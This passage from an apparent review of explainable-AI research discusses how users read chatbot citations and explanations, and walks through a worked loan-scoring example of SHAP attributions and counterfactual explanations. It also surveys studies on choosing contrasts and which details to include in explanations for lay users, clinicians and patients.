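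Most of the students thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results. This was close to the truth, since Copilot did search the web for information. But a language model can introduce errors when it writes up what it has found, and can attach the wrong source to a statement.

The students found Copilot's citations reassuring and often saw no need to open them. One student, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, opened a citation during the session and at first thought the website was a reliable health source. It was actually about training people to talk with someone in distress, and had "sage and thyme" in its address. The student still thought Copilot's statement about a risk of bleeding was correct because it sounded logical, but began to have some doubts.

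Students who wanted to check an answer usually used a search engine, where they might find the same pages Copilot had used. Seymour and colleagues suggest a button that opens the user's question in a search engine, or a marker on answers that may be unreliable, neither of which requires the user to ask how Copilot works.

The study does not show that the students were uninterested in this, because they had tasks to complete and the interviewers had declined to answer questions about how Copilot worked while introducing it. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4, which Copilot used at the time, so mistaken citations may now be less common. If they are, people have even less reason to open citations, and the remaining mistakes could be harder to catch.

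### What makes an answer hard to understand

Many people who use a chatbot need help with the answer itself. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analysed more than 84,000 real conversations about finance and health, nearly all with ChatGPT and the rest with Google's Gemini. The conversations took place between July and October 2025, and users in the United States had agreed to share them for payment. As signs of difficulty, the researchers looked for repeated or rephrased requests and for requests to clarify an answer the user found confusing.

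How often people asked for clarification depended on what they were trying to do. When they wanted to learn about a financial subject, the odds that they would ask were about 2.6 times as high as in other finance conversations, after the researchers accounted for the topic and features of the answers. When they were looking up a simple fact, the odds were about a quarter lower. Health conversations showed the same pattern, although learning had a smaller effect. Complex research was more strongly linked to repeated requests, with odds about twice as high as usual in finance and 1.7 times as high in health.

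Shorter answers were not reliably easier to understand. In finance, people asked for clarification less often after longer answers when nouns, verbs and adjectives made up a small share of the words, but more often when these made up a large share. Headings, lists and bold type did not consistently help either. In both finance and health, people repeated their requests more often when answers had more of this formatting, though in health they also asked for clarification less often.

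These are correlations, and someone learning about pensions for the first time may struggle with any answer. People also repeat requests for reasons other than confusion, such as wanting a better answer after understanding the first. Even so, the results suggest that an interface could offer more help to someone who is learning or comparing options than to someone who wants a single fact. In many cases, that help would explain a term or a step in the answer without mentioning the model.

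### Agents that act for the user

Chatbot users can read an answer before deciding what to do, but a personal agent may act on its own, for example by sending an e-mail or making a purchase. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Sundar (2026) argues that people will need less routine back-and-forth with such agents but more communication that helps them oversee them. The explanations should cover the agent's actions, how it carries them out, its uncertainty, and its coordination. Sundar also suggests letting users choose which explanations they see and when.

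Sundar's argument comes from communication theory and is not tested with users. The suggestion about choice fits what the focus groups wanted for recommendations, but skipping an explanation has different consequences when an agent is acting for the user. A person who ignores an explanation in Merlin may write down the wrong bird, while a person who has turned off an agent's explanations may discover a mistaken payment only after the money has gone. The people who saw no need for explanations in everyday searches could still look at the results and choose between them, so their preference is weak evidence about software that acts before they have looked. For actions that are hard to undo, showing everyone some information would probably be safer.

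### How far to trust what people say they want

All these studies depend to some extent on what people say or ask, which can be a poor guide to what would help them. For example, the students liked Copilot's citations because they made the answers look traceable, but a citation can't help anyone find a mistake unless someone opens it. Some of Merlin's users foresaw a similar problem. One worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would mislead people trying to learn about birds.

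People can also fail to ask for information they could use. Students who believed that a poor answer was their own fault had no reason to ask whether Copilot was unreliable. Seymour and colleagues discovered this belief by asking students why Copilot had included particular information and what else it might have returned. Asking which explanations they would like might not have revealed it.

But what people say is still useful evidence, because some of them raised their own problems instead of simply agreeing to something a researcher had offered. Merlin's users described problems they had met in the app, and some had spent time experimenting to solve them. Many of the people in the finance and health conversations asked for clarification because they were stuck.

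People can probably say what they are trying to do more reliably than they can say which explanation would help them do it. The eight Merlin users who wanted to see the app's confidence were trying to work out when to believe it. Showing a percentage beside each bird might help, but someone would have to test whether people who saw the percentage accepted fewer wrong identifications.

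## Matching the type of explanation to the question

Once a team knows what its users are asking, it has to choose a kind of explanation that could answer their questions. The question bank by Liao and colleagues includes a mapping from explanation methods to the questions they can help answer. Some methods answer a question directly, and others only in some cases. For example, a small decision tree that approximates a neural network shows roughly how the network decides in general, but it may be wrong about how the network decided for a particular person.

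The mapping is based on the information each method produces, and four other specialists in explainable AI reviewed it. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) object in *EUCA* that it came without user studies showing that users can find their answer in the matching explanation.

### A loan application as an example

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this model:

score = 0.05 × income in thousands of euros − 0.8 × payments missed in the last 12 months + 0.1 × years in the current job − 1.5

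The bank approves any application that scores 0 or above. One applicant earns €30,000, has missed two payments and has been in the same job for three years. The score is 1.5 − 1.6 + 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.3, so the bank refuses. The average applicant earns €40,000, has missed 0.5 payments, has been in the same job for five years, and scores 0.6. Few real models are this simple, but the simplicity lets readers check every answer by hand.

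| Question | Type of explanation | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model decide in general? | Weights, rules or a decision tree for the whole model | The formula above |
| Why did the bank refuse? | Feature attribution, a rule for this case, or similar past cases | Mostly the missed payments, then income |
| Why did it not approve? | Counterfactual | With no missed payments, the score would have been 0.3 |
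| What if the income were €40,000? | A curve of the score against income | The score would be −0.8, still a refusal |
| What would have to change for approval? | Counterfactual | No missed payments, or an income of €56,000 |
| What could change without altering the result? | A rule for this case, or similar cases with the same result | Income, as long as it stays below €56,000 |
| What are the data, the output and the performance like? | Facts about the system | Which past loans the model learned from, what a score means, how often it is wrong |

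The facts in the last row describe the system rather than a single decision. One of the IBM practitioners whom Liao and colleagues interviewed called information about data and output "static explanations", which users mostly want when they start using a system. These facts can still matter a great deal. If the bank's past loans included hardly any self-employed people, someone should know that before relying on the model to assess self-employed applicants, and an attribution for a single applicant would not reveal it.

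Several types of explanation can answer a "why" question. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends either feature attributions or comparable cases for users who want to know the reason for a prediction. The choice depends on the user's task. Liao and colleagues describe people who analyse natural resources and already reason by analogy. Similar cases gave them clues about when something had formed, which was more useful than an account of the algorithm.

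### How an attribution divides up a score

A feature attribution needs a method for dividing credit or blame among the inputs. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is widely used. It adapts a method from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output.

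The calculation starts with the score the bank would expect if it knew nothing about the applicant, which is 0.6. It then fills in the applicant's values one at a time and notes how much the expected score changes at each step. An input's effect may depend on which values are already there, so the method averages over every possible order. The Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

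Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any group of inputs without *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when the bank knows only the values in *S*. The term in square brackets is the change that input *i* makes. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when *i* comes first, 1/6 for each of the two ways it can come second, and 1/3 when it comes last.

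In a linear model with independent inputs, the order makes no difference. Filling in the missed payments first lowers the expected score from 0.6 to −0.6, and filling them in last lowers it from −0.1 to −1.3. The change is −1.2 either way, so the formula shrinks to the input's weight times its distance from the average:

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

| Input | Weight | Distance from average | Attribution |
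|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.05 | 30 − 40 = −10 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | −1.2 |
| Years in job | 0.1 | 3 − 5 = −2 | −0.2 |

The attributions add up to −1.9, the difference between the applicant's −1.3 and the average of 0.6. The short form may not hold if inputs are correlated, for instance because people who stay in a job longer tend to earn more. Knowing one value then changes what the bank should expect the other to be, and versions of SHAP that handle this differently can give the same applicant different attributions.

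Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) use the same weight-times-distance arithmetic in *Transferable XAI* to present linear explanations to lay users. Measuring from the average removes the constant (−1.5 in the loan model), which they expected these users to find confusing.

The three attributions answer "why" well. The missed payments lowered the score more than twice as much as the income did. But an applicant can't tell from them what to change. Bringing the missed payments, the largest problem, to the average would only raise the score to −0.1, and the bank would still refuse. Nor can the applicant tell from the −0.5 for income that approval would take another €26,000 a year.

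Somebody who knew the weights could work this out because the model is linear. Suppose instead that the bank gave 1.5 points for any income below €35,000 and 2 points for any income above that. This person's attribution for income, compared with the average applicant, would still be −0.5, but no pay rise would bring the score above −0.8. The same attribution can therefore be consistent with quite different advice.

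### The smallest change that gives the wanted result

The change an applicant needs is the subject of a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the input that yields the wanted output. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of explanation methods, uses essentially this definition. Mathematically, the method looks for a new input *x′* as close as possible to the real input *x*:

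$$\text{minimise } d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ge 0$$

The function *f* is the bank's score, and *d* measures the distance between two applications. If only one input changes, the applicant needs either no missed payments, an income of €56,000, or 16 years in the job. Reducing missed payments from two to one would leave the score at −0.5.

Deciding which of these changes is smallest requires a common scale for euros and missed payments. If one missed payment counts as much as €5,000 of income, removing both payments is a change of €10,000, much smaller than a rise of €26,000. If one missed payment counts as much as €20,000, the pay rise is smaller. At €12,000, the smallest change is to combine one fewer missed payment with €10,000 more income, which brings the score to exactly 0. The developers have to choose this scale, and an applicant who sees only the result cannot know that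 they did. *Imaginative Thought* puts the number of algorithms for generating counterfactuals at several hundred, and they differ partly in how they measure distance.

The applicant may be unable to make even a change that is small on this scale. Inputs can also change together. If the applicant asks what would happen with a new job that paid €50,000, a curve that varies only income gives a score of −0.3. But a new job would also reset the years in the job to zero, so the correct score is −0.6.

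### Using an explanation for the wrong question

People often look to an explanation for answers it does not contain. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) calls the results out-of-scope interpretations and studies them in a setting much like the loan example. A neural network scored applications for a higher credit card limit, using six facts about each applicant. Nine people with no formal training in machine learning saw explanations of one applicant's score of 31: a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves, each showing how the score would change if one fact varied and the rest stayed the same.

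After studying each explanation, participants answered four questions using that explanation alone. They had to name the facts that most affected the score, decide whether a particular fact had raised or lowered it, predict how increasing that fact would change the score, and suggest how the applicant could reach 50. No explanation contained the answers to all four. Participants generally understood what an explanation did show, but when an answer was missing, they rarely noticed and instead made an assumption to fill the gap.

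Four of the nine used the attributions to predict what an increase would do. One reasoned that three facts had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". In the loan model, the number of missed payments has a negative attribution because it is too high, so by this reasoning an applicant should miss more payments. Few people would make that mistake, since they already know that missed payments count against an applicant. It is easier to make with the number of existing loans, which could plausibly count for or against an applicant.

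Seven people assumed that the facts in the counterfactual were the most important reasons for the original score. A loan applicant told only that an income of €56,000 would have been enough might also conclude that income was the main problem. All nine tried to rank the facts from the curves, for example by looking for the steepest one. However, a steep curve does not necessarily mean that a fact contributed much to the score. In the loan model, an applicant earning exactly €40,000 has an income line as steep as everyone else's but an income attribution of zero.

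Xuan and colleagues then put all three explanations on one screen, so the answer to every question was available. This did not reliably correct the mistakes. People tended to rely on the explanation they found most intuitive and to ignore the others or treat them as confirmation. A chatbot that answered questions with the appropriate explanation also failed to correct many mistakes, apparently because it never told people why the first explanation had been unsuitable.

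The researchers therefore built a chatbot that does both. If someone asks a question the explanation on the screen can't answer, the chatbot first explains why and then shows one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who each saw either attributions or curves. Some received only the explanation with a brief note, some also had a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits without offering another, and the rest had the full chatbot. Everyone practised on two applicants and then answered ten questions about two new ones without the chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

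| Out-of-scope questions recognised | Explanation only | Limits pointed out | Limits and another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who used the full chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer (80.4% against 67.6% with attributions), so they had not just learned to reply "cannot tell" every time. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, and had to ask at least ten questions. No group in the online study had a chatbot that supplied another explanation without mentioning limits, so the evidence that such a chatbot would not be enough comes from the nine interviews.

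The researchers classified 77.5% of the questions people typed as going beyond the explanation on the screen. Among people who saw attributions, the most common of these questions was what the applicant could do to change the score. The percentage is rough because a language model sorted the questions and participants had to ask something. Still, if a bank shows only attributions, many applicants will probably look for advice in them.

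### Carrying an explanation over to another model

People can also apply an explanation to the wrong model. Suppose the bank has a second model for mortgages, which gives years in the job three times the weight but is otherwise the same. The applicant's attribution for years in the job is −0.6 in the mortgage model, instead of −0.2. Someone who assumed that this model worked like the first would underestimate how much a short time in the job matters for a mortgage.

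Wang and colleagues studied 16 students who learned about one model, such as a predictor of diabetes risk, and then had to estimate the output of a related one, such as a predictor of heart disease risk. Without an explanation of the second model, students tended to reuse the weights from the first. When each model had a separate explanation, they found it burdensome to memorise two lists of weights.

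The researchers' alternative is to explain the second model by its differences from the first. In one example, body mass index has a similar influence on both predictions, while age counts 1.6 times as much for heart disease as for diabetes. Average blood sugar works in the opposite direction and has about a fifth of the influence. The method fits both explanations together and penalises differences between them, so that most weights stay the same and people have less to remember. For the mortgage model, such an explanation could be a single sentence about years in the job.

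In an experiment with 400 people, those who saw the differences made the most accurate estimates for the second model and best understood how the weights compared, but they did not find the explanations easier to use. Another experiment, with 222 people, used models with different inputs, such as body mass index in one and height and weight in the other, so the explanation needed a grid of numbers to translate between them. It helped people to see how the inputs were related, but the results were weaker for health risks than for air pollution, and two students in the preliminary sessions did not understand the grid.

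Both experiments used guessing outputs as a proxy task. The main accuracy measure compared people's guesses with a simplified linear explanation, not with the neural network. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that less motivated or less numerate users might struggle more. The finding about reusing old weights seems the more general one, because anyone who uses two similar systems could reuse weights without a special interface.

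### What people choose for different goals

The mapping from questions to explanation types is based on what the methods can do. Jin and colleagues instead asked people to choose explanations. In 2019 they interviewed 32 adults in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of AI. Participants imagined using AI to estimate the price of a house they were selling, check their risk of diabetes, decide whether to buy a self-driving car, or study birds for a biology exam. For each situation, the researchers described several goals, such as deciding whether to trust the AI or finding out how to lower the predicted risk. Participants then selected, ranked and combined cards that showed 12 forms of explanation, and could sketch their own.

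| Form | Goals it suited | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Checking a decision | People can mistake the numbers for causes |
| Plot of one input's effect | Improving the result, finding bias | It leaves out how inputs interact |
| Similar example | Checking a decision | It does not highlight what to compare |
| Typical example | Checking a decision, finding bias | People may not see the point of a typical case |
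| Counterfactual example | Improving the result, telling similar cases apart | It can be confusing |
| Rules | Learning, writing reports, discussing the decision with others | Complete rules become too long |
| Decision tree | Comparing results, thinking through alternatives | It contains too much information |

The remaining cards covered background facts, such as the model's performance, and the combined effects of several inputs. The choices agree fairly well with Liao and colleagues' mapping. Attributions suited people who wanted to check a decision, while counterfactuals and plots suited those who wanted a different result. But the question bank has no category for discussing a decision with one's family or writing a report, and people found rules useful for these goals. The refused applicant could easily repeat a rule at home, such as "with two missed payments and three years in this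 job, we need €56,000".

The right type of explanation can also vary between people who look at the same output. Jin and colleagues describe a house seller who wants to raise the predicted price and an estate agent who wants to know why the prediction differs from their own valuation. A counterfactual might help the seller, but the agent might find attributions or the prices of similar houses more useful.

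The study measured which forms of explanation people expected to help them. Because the situations and the content of the cards were invented, it did not test whether the chosen cards led to better decisions. People can also judge a useful explanation unfavourably. Jin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 1,150 users of a drawing game in which an AI guessed what they had drawn. Those who saw similar drawings felt they understood the AI better and thought it more capable. Drawings from other categories did not always improve people's opinion of the AI, partly because they exposed its limitations, which would be useful to know when deciding how far to rely on it.

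Jin and colleagues recommend trying out cards with users instead of choosing an explanation directly from a mapping. The two approaches work well together, since a team can use the mapping to rule out explanations that lack the necessary information and then let users choose among the rest.

### Doctors, patients and developers

A person's role affects which questions matter most to them. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about systems that support medical decisions. The clinicians wanted to know how to use the output and act on it within their existing work. The AI experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance measures. If AI experts chose the explanations on their own, they might therefore describe the system in detail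 without giving clinicians much help with their patients.

Researchers still know little about which types of explanation clinicians value most, according to *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*. For medical images, some evidence favours examples, including counterfactuals. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, found more consistent benefits for these than for attributions. It highlights an experiment with 118 participants in which counterfactual images beat two kinds of heatmap on every measure, including trust and satisfaction. One reason may be that a counterfactual image can show what a region would look like with a different diagnosis, whereas a heatmap only marks the region and the viewer still has to work out what is wrong there.

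Patients and their doctors may want different explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study that presented clinical scenarios to physicians and to people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. This would make sense if physicians mainly want to check a diagnosis while patients wonder what could have turned out differently. Physicians may also have a use for counterfactuals, since most of the clinicians in the hospital project described earlier asked how they could reduce a patient's risk.

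Satisfaction is also a less reliable guide for patients than for physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. Fluent explanations could convince people of a wrong diagnosis. This effect was much weaker among people with more clinical training, but it did not disappear. A patient who is satisfied with a counterfactual may be unable to tell that the diagnosis behind it is wrong.

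## Deciding what to leave out and what to compare with

A bank that uses feature attribution to explain a decision must still choose whom to compare the applicant with and which of the resulting numbers to mention. These two choices determine most of what the applicant learns.

### One refusal, two comparisons

In the loan example, the attributions compared the refused applicant with the average applicant. Suppose the applicant instead asks why the bank approved a neighbour who also earns €30,000, has missed no payments and has been in the same job for two years. The neighbour's score is 1.5 − 0 + 0.2 − 1.5 = 0.2. The bank can explain the difference between their scores with the same arithmetic, using the neighbour's values in place of the averages.

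| Input | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5 | 0 |
| Missed payments | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| Years in job | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Difference in score | −1.9 | −1.5 |

Income doesn't contribute to the gap because both people earn the same. The missed payments account for more than the whole gap, and the applicant's extra year in the job counts slightly in their favour. Both columns are correct, but only the first would lead a reader to think that low income was part of the problem.

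### Working out which alternative someone has in mind

People seldom name the foil, so their listeners have to infer it. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, studied how listeners do this. About 200 people in the United States read 15 short scenes, including one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group chose which of three alternatives, such as turning on the air conditioning, a person had in mind when asking why Sally opened the window. Of the three other groups, one judged what could happen next before knowing what Sally did, another judged which alternative was most similar to what she did, and the third judged what could have happened instead.

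The judgements of what could have happened instead matched the inferred foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for judgements of similarity and 0.58 for judgements of what could happen next. This raises a concern about the many explanation methods that use the model's nearest alternative as the foil, because it may not be the alternative a person would have expected.

Language models varied in how well they did the same task. Llama-3.1-70B chose the most common human answer in 12 of the 15 scenes and GPT-5.2 in 10, while two small models did so in six and five, about as many as expected from guessing. Newer models may do better, but a real system would also have to generate the alternatives, which the experiment supplied.

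When a question doesn't name a foil (the alternative the user expected), a system can avoid guessing by asking the user or by covering every possibility. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) takes the second approach for programs that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The program combines the reasons for rejecting each valid alternative, so the answer should include the reason the user wanted, but it may include many others too.

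### Anticipating a likely mistake

Another approach uses the mistake people usually make as the foil. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) by asking people to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes exercising indoors with others.

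The researchers collected choices that other laypeople had made without help and trained a simple model to predict them. The model predicted that people would choose resistance training for Natalie, whereas the AI recommended pilates. The system then used weights learned from an expert's choices to identify where the two exercises differed for her. A language model turned the result into an explanation saying that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and its indoor group setting.

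The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with one form of help or none, and then five more alone. The table shows how they did on the last five, adjusted for their results on the first five.

| Help with the 14 questions | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% |
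| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% |

Explanations that used the predicted mistake as the foil had a statistically significant advantage over ordinary explanations, but it was less than half a question out of five, and nobody tested whether it lasted. Their advantage over explanations that used a random exercise was not quite significant. The study is therefore better evidence that contrast helps than that predicting the foil accurately helps. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even a random exercise often suited the person in some way, which would not be true of a random medical treatment.

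Contrast did not improve decisions while people had the AI's help. They were right 56% of the time when the explanation used the predicted mistake as the foil and 58% with the ordinary explanation, not a significant difference. Overreliance, or accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, was 58% with both. The researchers had designed the AI to make mistakes, and whenever it did, the foil was an even worse exercise, so people who compared only the two exercises on the screen could not find the right one.

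Comparing the AI's choice with the participant's own answer removes the need to guess what the participant would choose. But people who answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the comparison before answering.

### Criteria for choosing reasons

A comparison can still produce more differences than people want to read. The loan model has three inputs, but many models have hundreds. Four criteria can help a system choose which differences to include.

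| Criterion | How a system can apply it | What the refused applicant might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | Rank the attributions and keep the largest | The missed payments lowered the score most |
| Abnormality | Find values that are rare in the data, or ask people which inputs would surprise them | Few applicants have missed two payments |
| Changeability | Ask people which inputs they can change, and how easily | Missed payments stop counting after 12 months |
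| Novelty | Keep track of what the person already knows | The bank counts a payment the applicant had forgotten |

Only the size of an effect comes straight from the model. For the others, somebody has to supply information about the data, the inputs or the reader. For instance, the loan model only counts missed payments from the last 12 months. Once both missed payments are older than that, the bank will approve the loan, provided nothing else gets worse. Without that information, an algorithm might treat past missed payments as unchangeable because nobody can undo them.

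In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add relevance, meaning what the reader would consider important to the task. They recommend different criteria for different readers, which can lead to opposite choices. Someone using an AI to judge film reviews wants to see the words that matter for that judgement, while an engineer looking for faults wants to see words that influenced the AI but should not have. The system might therefore ask engineers which inputs a model should ignore.

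### Asking people what is relevant

Lai and colleagues tested selection by relevance with an AI that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They trained it on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes. For each review, it highlighted the ten words that had most influenced its classification, sometimes including "this" and "to", which reveal nothing about the reviewer's opinion. The researchers asked people which words were relevant in ten sample reviews and trained a small model to predict their answers for other reviews. They then greyed out the highlighted words that the model predicted people would consider irrelevant.

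In the first experiment, 118 people judged 20 reviews, and those who saw selected highlights had given their own views on the sample reviews. Selection did not significantly change their accuracy or overreliance. The views people gave depended on how the researchers asked for them. People who were asked to name relevant words listed about 11 on average, most of them positive, while people who checked the AI's highlights approved about 52.

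The second experiment, with 161 people, based its selection on the majority opinion of the earlier participants who had checked highlights. Selection raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and cut overreliance from 44.4% to 31.5% for randomly chosen reviews, but it again made no significant difference for the 20 reviews from the first experiment.

Selection probably helped because almost anyone can recognise praise or a complaint. When the AI was wrong about a random review, greying out words increased the share of highlighted words that supported the right answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. Lai and colleagues doubt that this would work if the people whose views were used knew little about the subject. Laypeople choosing relevant features in an X-ray, for example, might remove useful features and keep irrelevant ones.

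### Telling people what they do not know

A reason can be relevant but useless because the person asking already knows it. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that puts a birthday cake out on the patio. It knows that the cake must stay cool, that it is too big for the fridge and that the patio is cold. If the owner asks why the cake is outside, "it has to stay cool" will not help, because the owner already knows that and expected the robot to put the cake somewhere else cool.

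In their proposed model, the robot tracks how likely its owner is to share each of its beliefs. A belief gets the most support if the owner has stated it, less if the robot knows that the owner has seen or acted on it, and less still if the robot has only relied on it before without the owner objecting. When the owner asks for an explanation, of the beliefs it used, the robot gives the one with the least support. If that belief is about the temperature on the patio, the robot says that the patio is cold. If the owner has just been outside, it might mention the size of the fridge instead.

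This could also remove the need to infer the foil. The robot does not have to determine whether the owner expected the cake in the fridge or the hallway, as long as it finds the fact the owner was missing. But several beliefs may have no support, and an owner who did not object may not have noticed what the robot did. Spillner and colleagues did not test the model with users, and it requires a system that reasons with explicit facts and rules.

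### When more detail hides a mistake

Experiments with a total of 3,800 participants suggest that people do not simply ignore details they do not need, so explanations may need to leave some out. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of flats in New York with help from a linear model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same facts about each flat and the same predictions, but only some saw the model's weights. In most of the experiments, the model used two inputs for some participants and eight for others.

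People who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model, even though following the model would have made their estimates for ordinary flats more accurate.

The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to this estimate than people who could not, even though the weights showed where the error came from. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and showing the weights no longer made a difference. In the fourth, showing the weights again kept people closer to the model's estimate, but this effect largely disappeared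 when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

The fourth experiment used only the two-input model, so showing even two weights was enough to do harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the flat. This would explain why the warning helped even though it added more text to the screen.

Written explanations from language models may cause similar problems. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) notes that many models give an answer, explain it and then restate it, and that relatively few studies have examined how features such as length affect critical thinking. Short explanations may still cause problems. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), the responses were under 180 words, yet when the model's answer was wrong, people were less accurate if the response included an explanation.

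### Six explanations of the same decision

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested contrast and selection together by asking 698 people in the United States to rank six explanations of one decision. They ran the survey in 2022 and assigned each person one of six situations: a refused loan, a warning of heart disease, a medical all-clear, a predicted late arrival for a meeting, film recommendations that suited the person, or film recommendations that did not.

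| Explanation | What it contained in the loan situation |
|---|---|
| Complete | All the facts about the applicant, favourable and unfavourable |
| Counterfactual | The employment and income that would have led to approval |
| Contrast with another person | How an approved customer differed |
| Contrast with the past | What had changed since the bank last approved a loan |
| Similar case, in full | Everything about the most similar refused customer |
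| Similar case, in brief | A few facts about a similar refused customer |

Participants ranked the explanations by how sufficient, understandable, useful and trustworthy they were, and by overall preference. On average, the complete explanation ranked first on every measure and the brief similar case ranked last. Participants found it harder to pick out the important information in the complete explanation, but said this explanation helped them most to understand the decision.

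The order changed with the situation. For the refused loan, people preferred the counterfactual and the contrast with another person. For the late arrival, they rated a contrast with the usual journey about as highly as the complete explanation, and for the heart warning they did the same with a contrast with another person. (The paper's discussion describes contrast as less effective in urgent or win-or-lose situations, which contradicts these results.)

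People also disagreed about whom they wanted to be compared with. Of the 77 who commented on this, 13 wanted no comparisons, 14 objected to being compared with others, and 17 liked being compared with typical or similar people. Participants also often preferred an explanation because it named a fact they already considered important, such as income for a loan.

The study does not show that complete explanations work better, because participants had no decisions to make and nobody tested their understanding. It also cannot separate the effects of contrast and selection, since all the contrastive explanations were short and the complete one made no comparison. The brief similar case may have done badly because it was a poor explanation. In the loan situation, the explanation was that another refused customer had a lower credit score, which hardly explains the applicant's own refusal.

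### Why the findings conflict

Ahn and colleagues list earlier results that seem to contradict each other. Contrastive explanations improved decisions in an emotion-recognition task, but in another study they did not align people's trust with the AI's reliability. Detailed explanations increased trust in some medical studies and overreliance in another. Ahn and colleagues attribute these conflicts to differences between situations and readers, and their own results support this for preferences.

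Much of the conflict may arise simply because the studies measured different things. People can prefer a complete explanation and still learn more from a contrastive one. In the exercise study, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. "More detail" also meant more facts about the person's case for Ahn and colleagues but the model's weights for Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, so neither study refutes the other. With the film reviews, whether the same explanations appeared to help depended on the test questions.

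### What selection can hide

Selecting by any of these criteria can leave out something the reader needs. If the bank compares the applicant only with the neighbour, its explanation leaves out income, although an income of €56,000 would have been enough for approval. A bank that chose its own foils could also make every refusal look like the applicant's fault.

Including only the facts people consider relevant carries another risk. Suppose the loan model also used postcodes. Few applicants would list their postcode as relevant, so the system might leave out the reason they would most want to challenge. Some of Ahn and colleagues' participants considered demographic facts such as age or gender unnecessary in an explanation, but that would be a bad reason to omit them if they had affected the decision.

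The usual reply is that a system can keep the details available, which helps people who know they want more. Lai and colleagues kept words available by greying them out instead of deleting them, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's weights until someone asks for them, though they did not test this. But an applicant who does not suspect that postcodes matter has no reason to look for them. Some users of the tutoring program described earlier never opened an explanation, and students using Copilot often saw no need to open its citations.

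Details on demand therefore seem suitable for information that would not change what the reader does, while anything that could, such as the warning about the unusual flat, belongs in the part everyone sees. Spillner and colleagues accept that medical and legal uses may require complete explanations, or the same explanation for everyone. In the loan example, a short explanation could still tell the applicant whom the bank compared them with, and that a higher income would also have changed the result.

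## Connecting an explanation to subject knowledge and the user's situation

A bank can leave facts out of a loan explanation to shorten it, but it can also add facts that its model does not contain. If it has told a refused applicant that missed payments lowered their score most, it could add subject knowledge, such as that people who have recently missed payments are more likely to miss others. It could also add a fact about the applicant's situation, such as that the older of their two missed payments will stop counting in March. Or it could turn the calculation into a story about a fictional customer who misses two payments, is refused a loan and applies again a year later.

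Each addition may help the applicant understand the refusal or decide what to do. But the model only multiplied the number of missed payments by −0.8. It contains no information about why missed payments matter, when this applicant's missed payments will expire or what happened to anyone else. An applicant who mistakes the added facts for the model's reasons will misunderstand the decision, even if every fact is true.

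### From a risk score to a clinical guideline

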